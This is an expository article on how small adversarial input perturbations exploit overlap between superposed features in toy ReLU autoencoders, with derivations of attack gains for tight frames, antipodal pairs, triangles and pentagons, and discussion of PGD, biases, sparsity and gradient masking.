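# How small input perturbations exploit interference between superposed features in toy models

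## The toy autoencoder, superposition and adversarial perturbations

Superposition means storing more features in a neural network layer than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a floppy ear in a picture or the use of French in a text. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that stores more than m features has to give some of them overlapping directions. Each overlapping feature slightly disturbs the value that the network reads out for the others. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input to spoil the network's output. Since 2022, several research groups have asked whether superposition helps explain why such small changes do so much damage. Much of this work uses networks small enough to inspect completely.

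### The toy autoencoder

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) introduced the autoencoder that most of this research starts from. The network compresses a list of n numbers into m numbers and is trained to reconstruct the original list. Each of the n inputs stands for one feature, which is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The sparsity imitates natural data, where most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head and most words in a text don't refer to a given person.

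The whole computation fits on two lines:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the input, h the hidden layer of m numbers, and W a matrix with m rows and n columns. The network uses the transpose of W, Wᵀ, to map the m numbers back to n. The bias b has one learned number per feature, and the ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average value of the squared error, which is the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features. The original version can weight features by importance. Gorton and Lewis (2025) later attacked networks of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and weighted all features equally.

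Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. When the feature has the value xᵢ, it adds xᵢwᵢ to the hidden layer, and h is the sum of these contributions. To recover feature i, the network takes the inner product of h with wᵢ. All the inner products between feature directions together form the overlap matrix, G = WᵀW. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths of the directions and its off-diagonal entries hold the overlaps. Multiplying everything out gives the readout of one feature, in the form that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, use:

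x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the feature's own value, scaled by the squared length of its direction. The sum over the other features is the interference. If m were as large as n, the network could make G the identity matrix, and there would be no interference. This is impossible when n is larger than m, because G has rank at most m. The network's output depends on W only through the overlaps in G = WᵀW. As Elhage and colleagues point out, applying the same rotation to every direction in the hidden layer leaves G, and therefore the network's behavior, unchanged.

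Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions: feature directions overlap, and some decoder can recover each feature to within a stated error. They add the second condition because any careless assignment of directions produces plenty of overlap.

### Why overlap pays when features are sparse

Without the ReLU it never pays. For a linear version of the autoencoder with equally important features, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result to write the loss as roughly

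Σᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum penalizes features the network leaves out, and the second penalizes interference. Suppose there are two features and one hidden dimension. Storing one feature and dropping the other gives a loss of 1. Storing both, one as +1 and the other as −1, reduces the first sum to zero, but the second sum squares their overlap of −1 and counts it twice, so the loss is 2. The loss is therefore lower when the network drops a feature, and in general the best linear network never represents more features than it has dimensions.

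The ReLU changes this calculation. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readout of the second is −1 before the ReLU and 0 after it, which is correct. Errors now arise only when both features are active. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the case where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Storing one feature and reading the other as always absent gives an expected squared error of p. Storing both in opposite directions gives 2p², because both readouts are wrong by 1 on the fraction p² of inputs where the features coincide. The two errors are equal at p = 0.5, but they are 0.1 and 0.02 at p = 0.1, and 0.01 and 0.0002 at p = 0.01. This advantage depends on the ReLU as well as on rarity, because the best linear readout of the same one-dimensional code explains only half of each feature's variance,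 however rare the features are.

A similar argument applies with more features. Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active on an input. As S approaches 1, most inputs have at most one active feature. When one feature is active, a negative overlap adds no loss because the ReLU removes it. A slightly negative bias can also remove a small positive overlap, although it lowers the readout of features that are present. The remaining damage occurs on the rarer inputs where several features are active and their interference compounds.

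Whether a feature gets a direction depends on the network's width m as well as on sparsity. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the autoencoder with 10,000 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Wide networks stored every feature, while narrow ones left out a whole group, even though all the features were statistically alike. The researchers explain this by comparing the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from storing it. A dropped feature adds the same loss at any width. In a network that stores everything, the loss per feature rises with the number of active features and falls roughly as 1/m. The width at which storing everything becomes worthwhile therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. Even the narrow networks stored more than m features, so they relied on superposition.

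### The shapes that training finds

In their best-known demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of unequal importance, with two hidden dimensions. On dense data, it stored the two most important features at right angles and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five features, with their directions forming a pentagon.

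Other settings give other shapes. The overlaps below assume directions of length exactly 1.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlap between two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 (neighbours), −0.81 (others) |

In the triangle, if only one of the three features is active, the other two readouts are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly at any strength. But if all three are active to the same degree, their directions sum to zero, and, as Shi and colleagues note, no decoder can distinguish the input from one with no active features. The pentagon packs features more tightly, which creates positive overlaps between neighbours that the ReLU alone does not remove. Training therefore produces a negative bias and slightly longer directions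 to compensate for what the bias subtracts.

Larger networks mostly combine these small shapes, each in its own subspace at right angles to the rest, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its group. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this neat geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model, and later work gives some support to that. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 features correlated in a circular pattern, like the months of the year. With six to ten hidden dimensions, the ReLU network formed antipodal pairs, but with fewer than six it arranged the features in a circle, where related features overlap positively and help to reconstruct each other. Interference is harmful when features are sparse and unrelated, as in most of the attack experiments, but it need not be harmful in general.

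### Features per dimension

To compare the degree of superposition across networks, researchers usually use the number of features per dimension, ‖W‖²_F / m. The squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all entries of W, which equals the sum of the squared lengths of all feature directions. A stored feature has a length near 1 and a missing one a length near 0, so the sum is roughly the number of stored features. The ratio is 2 for an antipodal pair and 2.5 for a pentagon of unit directions. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the ratio stays close to 2 over a wide range of sparsities, where antipodal pairs dominate, rather than rising smoothly as the data become sparser.

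The ratio is still only a proxy for the number of stored features. Four directions of length one half add as much to the sum as one direction of length 1, and the slightly stretched pentagon has a ratio a little above 2.5 even though it stores only five features. A more serious problem is that the ratio depends on the type of solution. A network that filters out interference needs directions of about unit length, so its ‖W‖²_F is close to the number of features. Prieto and colleagues show that ‖W‖²_F equals m for a network that instead projects correlated data onto their main directions of variation, as the best linear autoencoder does. Its ratio is exactly 1, the same as for a network without any overlap, however many features it lets through. Guo and colleagues partly avoid these problems by using a participation ratio, (Σ‖wᵢ‖²)² / Σ‖wᵢ‖⁴, which gives k for k directions of any equal length.

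The proxy seems good enough for the standard toy models. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained 100 of these models, with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the ratio and the superposition visible in the overlap matrix. The proxy failed when they had to estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits hidden activity into candidate features. The ratio computed from that network's weights was between 0.1 and 0.7, while the correct values were between 1 and 4.

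### Perturbations, budgets and projected gradient descent

An attacker replaces the input x with x + δ. The attack would be trivial if δ could be any size, so the attacker must keep its size within a budget ε. Size is commonly measured by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes, or the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input. With 100 inputs, an L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every input by 0.1, whereas an L2 budget of 0.1 allows a change of 0.1 to one input or 0.01 to each of the 100.

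An attack on a classifier succeeds if the network outputs the wrong class although the correct class has not changed. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy classifier. The autoencoder outputs a reconstruction, so the attacker tries to maximize the reconstruction error.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for a good δ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a general-purpose attack. It works as follows:

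1. Start from the original input or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells the attacker how the loss responds to a small change in each number.
3. Take a small step that raises the loss. Under an L∞ budget every input moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient; under an L2 budget the step follows the gradient itself.
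4. If δ now exceeds the budget, project it back. For L∞ this means cutting each change down to ε, and for L2 it means shrinking the whole of δ to length ε.
5. Repeat, and perhaps start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives the steps and projections for each norm. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, only one that is bad enough to be informative. Empirical evidence suggests that it usually comes close to the worst. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, though they acknowledge that isolated, much worse points might exist. In a toy model, researchers can also check PGD's result by calculating the best attack on a given readout directly from the weights.

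### Why toy models, and what they are for

The true features of a trained image classifier or language model are unknown, so researchers must estimate them, and a poor estimate could explain any disagreement between theory and experiment. In the toy autoencoder, the features are the inputs themselves, and WᵀW gives their overlaps. Gorton and Lewis say they start there because superposition can be measured exactly only where the true features are known. They can also raise or lower the amount of superposition by changing the sparsity of the data and see how this affects the attacks. The toy model is less realistic, however, and Elhage and colleagues themselves called it very unclear what carries over to real networks.

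Training adapts the autoencoder to the interference that its data produce. In the networks of Gorton and Lewis, which have 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, an input from the sparsest data activates about ten features. Their interference with any one readout is usually small, and the ReLU and the bias suppress much of it. An attacker isn't limited to such inputs and can, within the perturbation budget, nudge all 100 features at once, including those that would be zero in the data. The attacker can also match the sign of each nudge to the sign of that feature's overlap with a chosen target. Interference that is tolerable on ordinary inputs might then add up to a serious error. The experiments on toy models test whether it does, how large the error becomes, and whether attacks that use no information about the overlaps still exploit them.

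## How many small overlaps add up at one readout

The effect of an attack on a single readout is easiest to calculate without the ReLU and the bias, which can hide part of it. The network's output is then Gx, and the readout of feature i is the inner product of the input with row i of the overlap matrix G. For directions of length 1, the row holds a 1 for the feature itself and its overlaps with the others. Elhage and colleagues explain the link between superposition and adversarial examples by comparing two such rows:

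without superposition: (1, 0, 0, 0, …)

with superposition: (1, ε, −ε, ε, …)

Their ε is a small overlap between feature directions, but everywhere below, ε is the perturbation budget. With the first row, an attacker can change the readout only by changing the feature itself, while with the second, changing any other input also changes the readout slightly. More training data would not remove these overlaps because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the best network still uses superposition even with unlimited sparse data.

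### The best perturbation against one readout

Write gᵢ for row i of G. Adding δ to the input changes readout i by

gᵢ·δ = Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) δⱼ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Under an L2 budget this gives

gᵢ·δ ≤ ‖gᵢ‖ ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ‖gᵢ‖

The two sides are equal when δ points in the same direction as gᵢ and uses the whole budget, so the best perturbation is δ = ε gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖. The attacker changes each input in proportion to its overlap with the target, and with the same sign, so every term of the sum is positive. Reversing all the signs lowers the readout by the same amount. In their experiments, Elhage and colleagues used this formula to calculate one perturbation for each feature and kept the one that did the most harm. Stevinson and colleagues applied the same inequality to the difference between two class readouts.

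An L∞ budget leads to a different perturbation because it limits each input's change to ε. Feature j can therefore contribute at most ε|wᵢ·wⱼ|. The attacker maximizes every contribution at once by moving each input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its overlap with the target. The readout then changes by ε times the L1 norm of the row, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

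Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this sign attack for linear models. They tried it on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after they changed every pixel by 0.25. Such a classifier puts weight on many pixels because many pixels carry evidence, and the attack adds up small changes to all of them. Their explanation doesn't involve superposition. Any readout with a long row is vulnerable to this attack, whatever makes the row long. But in the toy autoencoder, each readout should depend on only one input, so its other entries are there only because directions overlap.

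### How the gain depends on features per dimension

Call the change in a readout divided by ε the gain. For the best L2 attack, the gain is ‖gᵢ‖, and its square is

‖gᵢ‖² = Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² = wᵢᵀ W Wᵀ wᵢ

For directions of length 1, the squared gain is the reciprocal of what Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. A feature in a pentagon has 2/5 of a dimension, so its gain is √(5/2).

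The calculation is simplest for a tight frame, a set of unit directions spread so evenly that WWᵀ equals n/m times the identity matrix. The triangle, tetrahedron, pentagon and antipodal pair are all tight frames. In a tight frame ‖gᵢ‖² = n/m for every feature, so the best L2 attack changes any readout by ε√(n/m). The gains given here follow from such frame identities by elementary steps and are not published findings.

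Part of this change is legitimate, because a readout should change when its own feature does. The feature itself contributes 1 to the row's squared length of n/m, and the overlaps contribute the other n/m − 1. If the attacker applies a perturbation of size ε only to the other features, the readout changes by at most ε√(n/m − 1), all of it from interference. For antipodal pairs, where n/m = 2, the largest possible change is about 1.41ε when the attacker can also perturb the feature itself and ε when it can't.

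Inside the network, the best attack on readout i moves the hidden layer by

Wδ = ε√(n/m) wᵢ

The attacker's perturbation, with a length of only ε, therefore has exactly the same effect on the hidden layer as raising feature i alone by ε√(n/m). No decoder, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish the two resulting inputs, because they produce the same hidden layer.

The same perturbation also disturbs the other readouts. The whole output changes by Gδ. For a tight frame, G has eigenvalue n/m in m directions and 0 in the rest, meaning it stretches vectors by those factors, so the length of the output change is at most (n/m)ε. The attack on a single readout reaches this maximum because gᵢ lies entirely in the space spanned by those m directions. Measured vulnerability should therefore grow with n/m at a rate that depends on the measure. In this linear model, the change at one readout grows as √(n/m),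 the length of the change in the whole output grows as n/m, and the square of that length, which is closer to what a squared-error loss measures, grows as (n/m)².

### Why no arrangement of directions avoids the attack

A less even arrangement might seem to leave the attacker less to work with, but the total amount of overlap has a lower limit. Shi and colleagues give it for n unit directions in m dimensions:

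Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

The bound follows from the eigenvalues of G, which add up to n because the diagonal entries of G are all 1. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, and the sum of their squares is smallest when these m are equal, so it is at least n²/m. That sum also equals the sum of all squared entries of G. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal gives the bound, which only tight frames reach.

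The average of ‖gᵢ‖² over all features is at least n/m, so at least one readout has a gain of √(n/m) or more. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero and they sum to n, so the largest is at least n/m, and some perturbation changes the whole output by at least (n/m)ε. Tight frames are therefore the best case for the defender. In an uneven arrangement, some features have a gain above √(n/m). When Elhage and colleagues' network put five features into three dimensions as a triangle plus an antipodal pair, the L2 gain was 1.22 for the features in the triangle and 1.41 for those in the pair. An even arrangement would give all five a gain of 1.29.

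A related limit, the Welch bound, applies to the largest single overlap:

maxᵢ≠ⱼ |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √( (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) )

The right-hand side is the root-mean-square overlap of a tight frame. Strohmer and Heath show in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* that a set of directions meets the Welch bound only if it is a tight frame in which all pairs overlap by the same absolute amount. For real vectors, this requires n to be at most m(m + 1)/2, but that condition is not always sufficient. For five directions in three dimensions, the bound is 0.408, but the smallest achievable maximum overlap is 0.447.

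Training a separate readout matrix, instead of reusing W, does not remove the limit. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove the same bound on total squared interference for every linear readout that returns each feature at full strength. Without that condition, a readout can go below the bound by scaling down its outputs, but this does not improve the ratio of interference to signal. In their example, scaling the readouts of a triangle down by factors of 10 and 20 reduces the largest interference term from 0.5 to 0.05, but the readouts of the features themselves shrink by the same factors. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best linear readout of a tight frame also scales down its outputs. It returns only m/n of each feature's value, which reduces the average error, and it multiplies the effect of the attack by m/n too.

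The tight-frame gain is a minimum that some trained networks come close to and others greatly exceed. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions with the best full-strength readout exceed the minimum mean squared interference by at most 0.05%, so being near the minimum doesn't show that training arranged the directions well. With the toy autoencoder's own readout, random directions do slightly worse, and the average ‖gᵢ‖² is 1 + (n − 1)/m instead of n/m. The researchers also examined 40 published matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from layers of a trained model, and found between 0.6% and 20% more interference than the minimum. An excess of 20% in the square raises the typical gain from other features by only about 10%. But in small networks that they trained with a squared-error loss, the excess was 19-fold to 32-fold.

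### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to follow number by number. Row 1 of its overlap matrix is

g₁ = (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

The squares add up to 2.5, so the row has length √2.5, or about 1.58. With a budget of ε = 0.1, the best L2 perturbation is

δ = (0.063, 0.020, −0.051, −0.051, 0.020)

This raises the first readout by 0.158. The feature's own change accounts for 0.063 of the increase, and the other four features add 0.095, mostly through the two that point away from the target. If the attacker leaves the first feature alone, the readout can rise by at most 0.122. The whole output changes by 2.5δ, which has length 0.25. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker changes every input by 0.1, matching the sign of each change to the corresponding entry of g₁, and the readout rises by 0.324.

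Like Elhage and colleagues' formula, the calculation lets inputs fall below zero, which never happens in the training data. If the attacker had to keep every feature at zero or above, and the two opposite features were already at zero, only changes to the target and its two neighbours could help. The L2 gain would then drop from 1.58 to 1.09.

Here are the gains for the standard shapes and for a larger network, all with unit-length directions:

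| Arrangement | One readout, L2 | Same, target feature left alone | One readout, L∞ | Whole output, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension per feature | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 1.15 | 0.58 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Triangle | 1.22 | 0.71 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Antipodal pair | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 1.58 | 1.22 | 3.24 | 2.5 |
| 100 features in 20 dimensions, tight frame | 2.24 | 2 | at most 20.9 | 5 |

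### One hundred features in twenty dimensions

In the larger network each overlap is smaller, but there are many more of them. A tight frame of 100 features in 20 dimensions has a root-mean-square overlap of about 0.2. Suppose all overlaps have this size. An attacker who uses the whole L2 budget on one other feature changes the target readout by only 0.2ε. If the attacker instead spreads the budget evenly over all 99 other features, each moves by about 0.1ε and contributes about 0.02ε to the readout, for a total of about 2ε. The best attack also moves the target feature, which contributes 0.45ε, while the other features contribute 1.79ε, for a total of 2.24ε.

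Gorton and Lewis, whose toy networks have these dimensions, say an attacker can make the sum of these small contributions arbitrarily large, subject to the perturbation budget. That condition is quite restrictive. For a fixed ε, the other features can contribute at most 2ε in a linear network that stores all 100 features evenly. A trained network of the same size may store fewer features. If it stored 40 features as 20 antipodal pairs, the total gain for each stored feature would be 1.41.

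The L∞ attack looks much stronger. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the 99 overlaps shows that their absolute values add up to at most √(99 × 4), or 19.9, so the readout changes by at most 20.9ε. In general the ceiling on the gain is

1 + √( (n − 1)(n/m − 1) )

A network reaches this ceiling only if all overlaps have the same absolute size. Strohmer and Heath's result implies that this is impossible for some n and m. If the overlaps instead followed a normal distribution with the same mean square, the gain would be about 17.

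Most of the difference between 2.24 and 20.9 arises because the sign attack makes a larger perturbation at the same ε. It moves all 100 inputs by ε, which gives an L2 length of 10ε, compared with ε for the L2 attack. Per unit of L2 length, the sign attack's gain is at most 2.09, slightly less than the best L2 attack's 2.24.

At a fixed n/m, the L2 gain stays the same as the network grows, but the L∞ ceiling grows roughly as √n. With 10,000 features in 2,000 dimensions, for example, n/m is still 5 and the L2 gain is still 2.24, but the L∞ ceiling rises to 201. In Goodfellow and colleagues' general argument, the effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs because they hold the average weight fixed, whereas here the overlaps shrink as the hidden layer gets wider. How much the actual L∞ gain grows with n depends on how the network distributes its overlaps. If the features form separate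 pentagons at right angles to each other, each readout overlaps with only four others, and the L∞ gain stays at 3.24 however many pentagons there are.

### Comparison with random noise and ordinary interference

Random noise changes one readout much less than the best attack of the same length. If δ has length ε but a random direction, it typically changes readout i by ε‖gᵢ‖/√n, so the best attack is √n times stronger. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is 0.22ε for noise against 2.24ε for the best attack. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that linear classifiers similarly withstand more random noise than adversarial perturbation, by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. The factor is also √n without superposition, when the row is (1, 0, 0, …), because most of the noise's length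 falls on inputs that don't affect the readout. Superposition multiplies the effects of both the noise and the attack by √(n/m), so the √n factor is not evidence of superposition.

The gap also helps explain why training on random noise gives a network little protection against adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a random ±ε added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for a network of the same type with ordinary training. Training on adversarial images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

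A comparison with the interference on ordinary inputs is more informative, because that is what training has adapted the network to. An ordinary input activates a few features, say k of them, and their contributions to another feature's readout have mixed signs and partly cancel. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, study random feature directions and put the typical interference from k active features, each with value 1, at about √(k/m). For a tight frame and an arbitrary input x, treating the signs as random gives a typical size of

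‖x‖ √( (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) )

Researchers usually set the attacker's L2 budget as a fraction ρ of the input's length, so that ε = ρ‖x‖. Elhage and colleagues and Gorton and Lewis both use 10%. The attacker can then produce interference of up to

ρ‖x‖ √( (n − m) / m )

Dividing this by the typical size gives ρ√(n − 1), which doesn't depend on m or the number of active features. The ratio n/m determines how much an attacker can achieve with a given budget, but the advantage over ordinary interference grows roughly as √n, where n is the number of features.

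With 100 features and a budget of 10%, an attacker has almost no advantage over ordinary interference. Suppose ten features are active with random values between 0 and 1, again in 20 dimensions, so the input has a length of about 1.83. Ordinary interference at an inactive feature's readout is then typically about 0.37, and an attacker can produce about the same amount without changing that feature. This is considerable compared with the average active value of 0.5, which is a reason to expect a network trained on such data to store fewer than 100 features.

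Even without an attacker, some readouts are unluckier than others. Li and colleagues show that, for a given hidden layer and random directions, the readouts of inactive features behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. The largest of many such draws lies well above the typical one. The following table expresses both quantities as multiples of typical interference, for a budget of 10% of the input's length:

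| Number of features | Best attack through other features | Unluckiest readout on an ordinary input |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.7 |

By this estimate, a 10% attack causes more interference than an ordinary input already causes at the readout it affects most only once there are about 1,000 features. Attacks on smaller networks can still do harm because they add to the ordinary interference, and the attacker can target the readout where that interference is already largest. If the network's bias cancels only the usual amount of interference, it may not cancel any of the extra.

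## What the ReLU, the bias and sparsity do to the attack

The gains calculated so far are for a linear network, but each readout in the toy autoencoder also has a bias and a ReLU. A readout is open when the sum of its signal, interference and bias is positive, and closed otherwise. An attack changes an open readout by exactly the amount calculated for the linear network, but has no effect on a closed one until it raises the sum above zero.

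### Absent and present features

An attacker can damage a readout by making an absent feature appear or by weakening a present one. The ReLU and the bias protect mainly against the first. When an input has no active features, every sum before the ReLU equals the bias, −c. An attack with gain γ and budget ε then leaves the readout at zero until ε reaches c/γ, and beyond that the readout equals γε − c. The readout of a present feature is already above zero, so even the smallest attack lowers it by γε, and the ReLU only keeps it from falling below zero.

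The margin for absent features is also limited because, as Gorton and Lewis point out, many small coordinated activations can together outweigh the bias. Suppose the bias is −0.2 and all of the target's overlaps have size 0.2, which is about typical for 100 features in 20 dimensions. Suppose also that the L2 budget is 0.18, or 10% of the length of an input with ten active features. Changing one other feature adds at most 0.036 to the sum, well within the margin. If the attacker spreads the budget evenly over k features, each moves by 0.18/√k and together they add 0.036√k, which exceeds 0.2 once k reaches 31. Under an L∞ budget of 0.18, six features are enough. An attacker who can only raise inputs can still exceed the margin if about half of the 99 other features overlap positively with the target.

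### The antipodal pair, the triangle and the pentagon

Which attacks work depends on the small shape and on whether inputs may be negative, which they never are in the training data.

For the antipodal pair, the two readouts are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If both inputs start at zero, an attacker who lowers x₂ to −0.1 raises the first readout to 0.1, although x₁ is still zero. This error is impossible if x₂ has to stay at zero or above, because the first readout then never exceeds x₁. An attacker can still weaken a feature without using negative inputs. If x₁ is 0.5, raising x₂ to 0.1 lowers the first readout to 0.4. The second readout stays at zero, so the output doesn't show that feature 2 is active.

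The triangle behaves similarly. Its first readout is ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2), so with nonnegative inputs the other two features can only lower it. To erase the readout of a feature of value 1 without changing the feature itself, the attacker has to raise both of the others to 1, which takes an L2 budget of 1.41, compared with 1 in the pair.

The pentagon has positive overlaps, so training gives it a negative bias. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the autoencoder's loss in the limit of extreme sparsity, where each input has exactly one active feature. It proves that several regular polygons in two hidden dimensions are critical points of this loss, where its gradient is zero. The square, which consists of two antipodal pairs, has unit-length directions and no bias. Minimizing the paper's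 formula for the pentagon gives directions of length 1.17 and a bias of −0.28, with overlaps of 0.42 between neighbours and −1.11 between non-neighbours.

This bias removes only part of the positive interference. When one feature has a value below about 0.67, both of its neighbours output zero. At a value of 1, the input to each neighbour's ReLU is 0.42 − 0.28, so the network outputs 0.14 for two absent features even without an attack.

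The table gives the largest change an attacker can cause in each shape under an L2 budget without perturbing the target feature itself. The input starts empty when the attack makes a feature appear, and starts with only the target active when the attack weakens it. If the formula gives a negative number, no feature appears. Like the linear gains, these values are elementary calculations, not published findings.

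| Shape | Absent feature appears, inputs free | Same, inputs at zero or above | Present feature weakens, inputs free | Same, inputs at zero or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | ε | 0 | ε | ε |
| Triangle | 0.71ε | 0 | 0.71ε | 0.71ε |
| Pentagon | 1.68ε − 0.28 | 0.60ε − 0.28 | 1.68ε | 1.57ε |

Keeping inputs at zero or above rules out one attack on the pair and the triangle, but it gives almost no protection against attacks that weaken a present feature. Training tends to produce negative overlaps between features, which let an attacker weaken a present feature by raising absent ones.

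The pentagon's bias gives good protection on an empty input. With inputs at zero or above, the attacker needs a budget of 0.47 to make a feature appear by perturbing the others. The protection is weaker when a feature is already active. If one feature has the value 0.5, its neighbours are only 0.07 below the threshold, and a budget of 0.12 is enough to activate one of them.

The bias also makes weak features easier to erase. In the pentagon, a feature of value 0.3 has a readout of only 0.13, and an attacker with a budget of 0.08 can reduce that readout to zero by raising the two opposite features. In the antipodal pair, which has no bias, erasing a feature of the same value takes a budget of 0.3.

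### A possible reason for the antipodal drop

Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability drops when a network's features settle into antipodal pairs, but left the cause for further study. The geometry of the features suggests two explanations, both untested.

One explanation is that antipodal pairs prevent absent features from appearing through interference. This protection requires nonnegative inputs and no positive overlaps between feature directions. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps, and only m mutually perpendicular antipodal pairs reach that limit. Antipodal pairs are therefore the densest arrangement with this protection, and a network that stores more than two features per dimension cannot have it. However, this explanation fits the experiment poorly, because Gorton and Lewis limit only the length of the perturbation, so their attack can push inputs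 below zero.

The other explanation also works with negative inputs. In a linear network, the best attack on an antipodal pair changes the whole output by 2ε. With the ReLU, only one of the pair's two readouts can be nonzero at a time, which reduces the largest change to 1.41ε. A triangle has fewer features per dimension than an antipodal pair, but when two of its features are equally active, both of their readouts are nonzero. Raising one of these features and lowering the other changes the output by 1.5ε.

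For a tight frame in general, a small attack can change the open readouts by at most

ε √(λn/m)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix restricted to the open readouts. It equals 1 when the open features are at right angles to each other, and it rises to n/m when every readout is open. In a network made of antipodal pairs, λ is always 1 because features from different pairs don't overlap. A network with slightly fewer features per dimension, trained on denser data, could have many open readouts that overlap, and so be more vulnerable. Researchers could check this by recording which readouts are open when they attack each network. Repeating the attack with inputs clipped at zero would test the first explanation.

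### Sparsity closes readouts and hides gradients

Sparsity makes superposition worthwhile during training. During the attack, it leaves most features absent, so the ReLU sets most readouts to zero. These two effects change together because the attack uses data as sparse as each network's training data.

Closed readouts hinder attacks that search by gradient. When a ReLU outputs zero, a tiny change to any input leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is also zero. Elhage and colleagues first tried gradient descent and had difficulty on extremely sparse inputs, where the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time. They attributed this to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are of little use to an attacker even though the network is not robust. They therefore used the calculated attacks described earlier, which need no gradients.

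A closed readout protects against perturbations up to its margin, but its gradient doesn't show whether larger ones would succeed. In the pentagon with an empty input, no perturbation smaller than 0.13 can make any feature appear, even if the attacker also changes the target. With a budget of 0.2, an attacker who knows the weights can make a feature appear at 0.15. Yet the gradient at the empty input is zero in every direction, just as it would be if no attack were possible.

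Even an open readout can have a zero gradient. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so it vanishes wherever the network reconstructs its input perfectly. Antipodal pairs and triangles perfectly reconstruct every input with a single active feature. Gorton and Lewis add a little random noise before taking one gradient step, which creates a small error and so a nonzero gradient. The noise can also open readouts whose sums are just below zero, but not those whose sums are far below it. On sparse inputs, their attack should therefore mostly distort features that are already present, even where making an absent feature appear would do more damage.

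Gorton and Lewis expect the closed readouts to make networks look more robust on sparse data. If so, their measurements understate how strongly vulnerability rises with superposition. This argument concerns only the inputs used for the attack and does not separate the effect of superposition from other ways training on sparser data changes a network.

### What compressed sensing guarantees

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than the vector has entries, is the main mathematical reason to think that superposition can work. Gorton and Lewis say its guarantees hold only with high probability under random conditions, not adversarial ones, and that the attack on superposed features is consistent with this.

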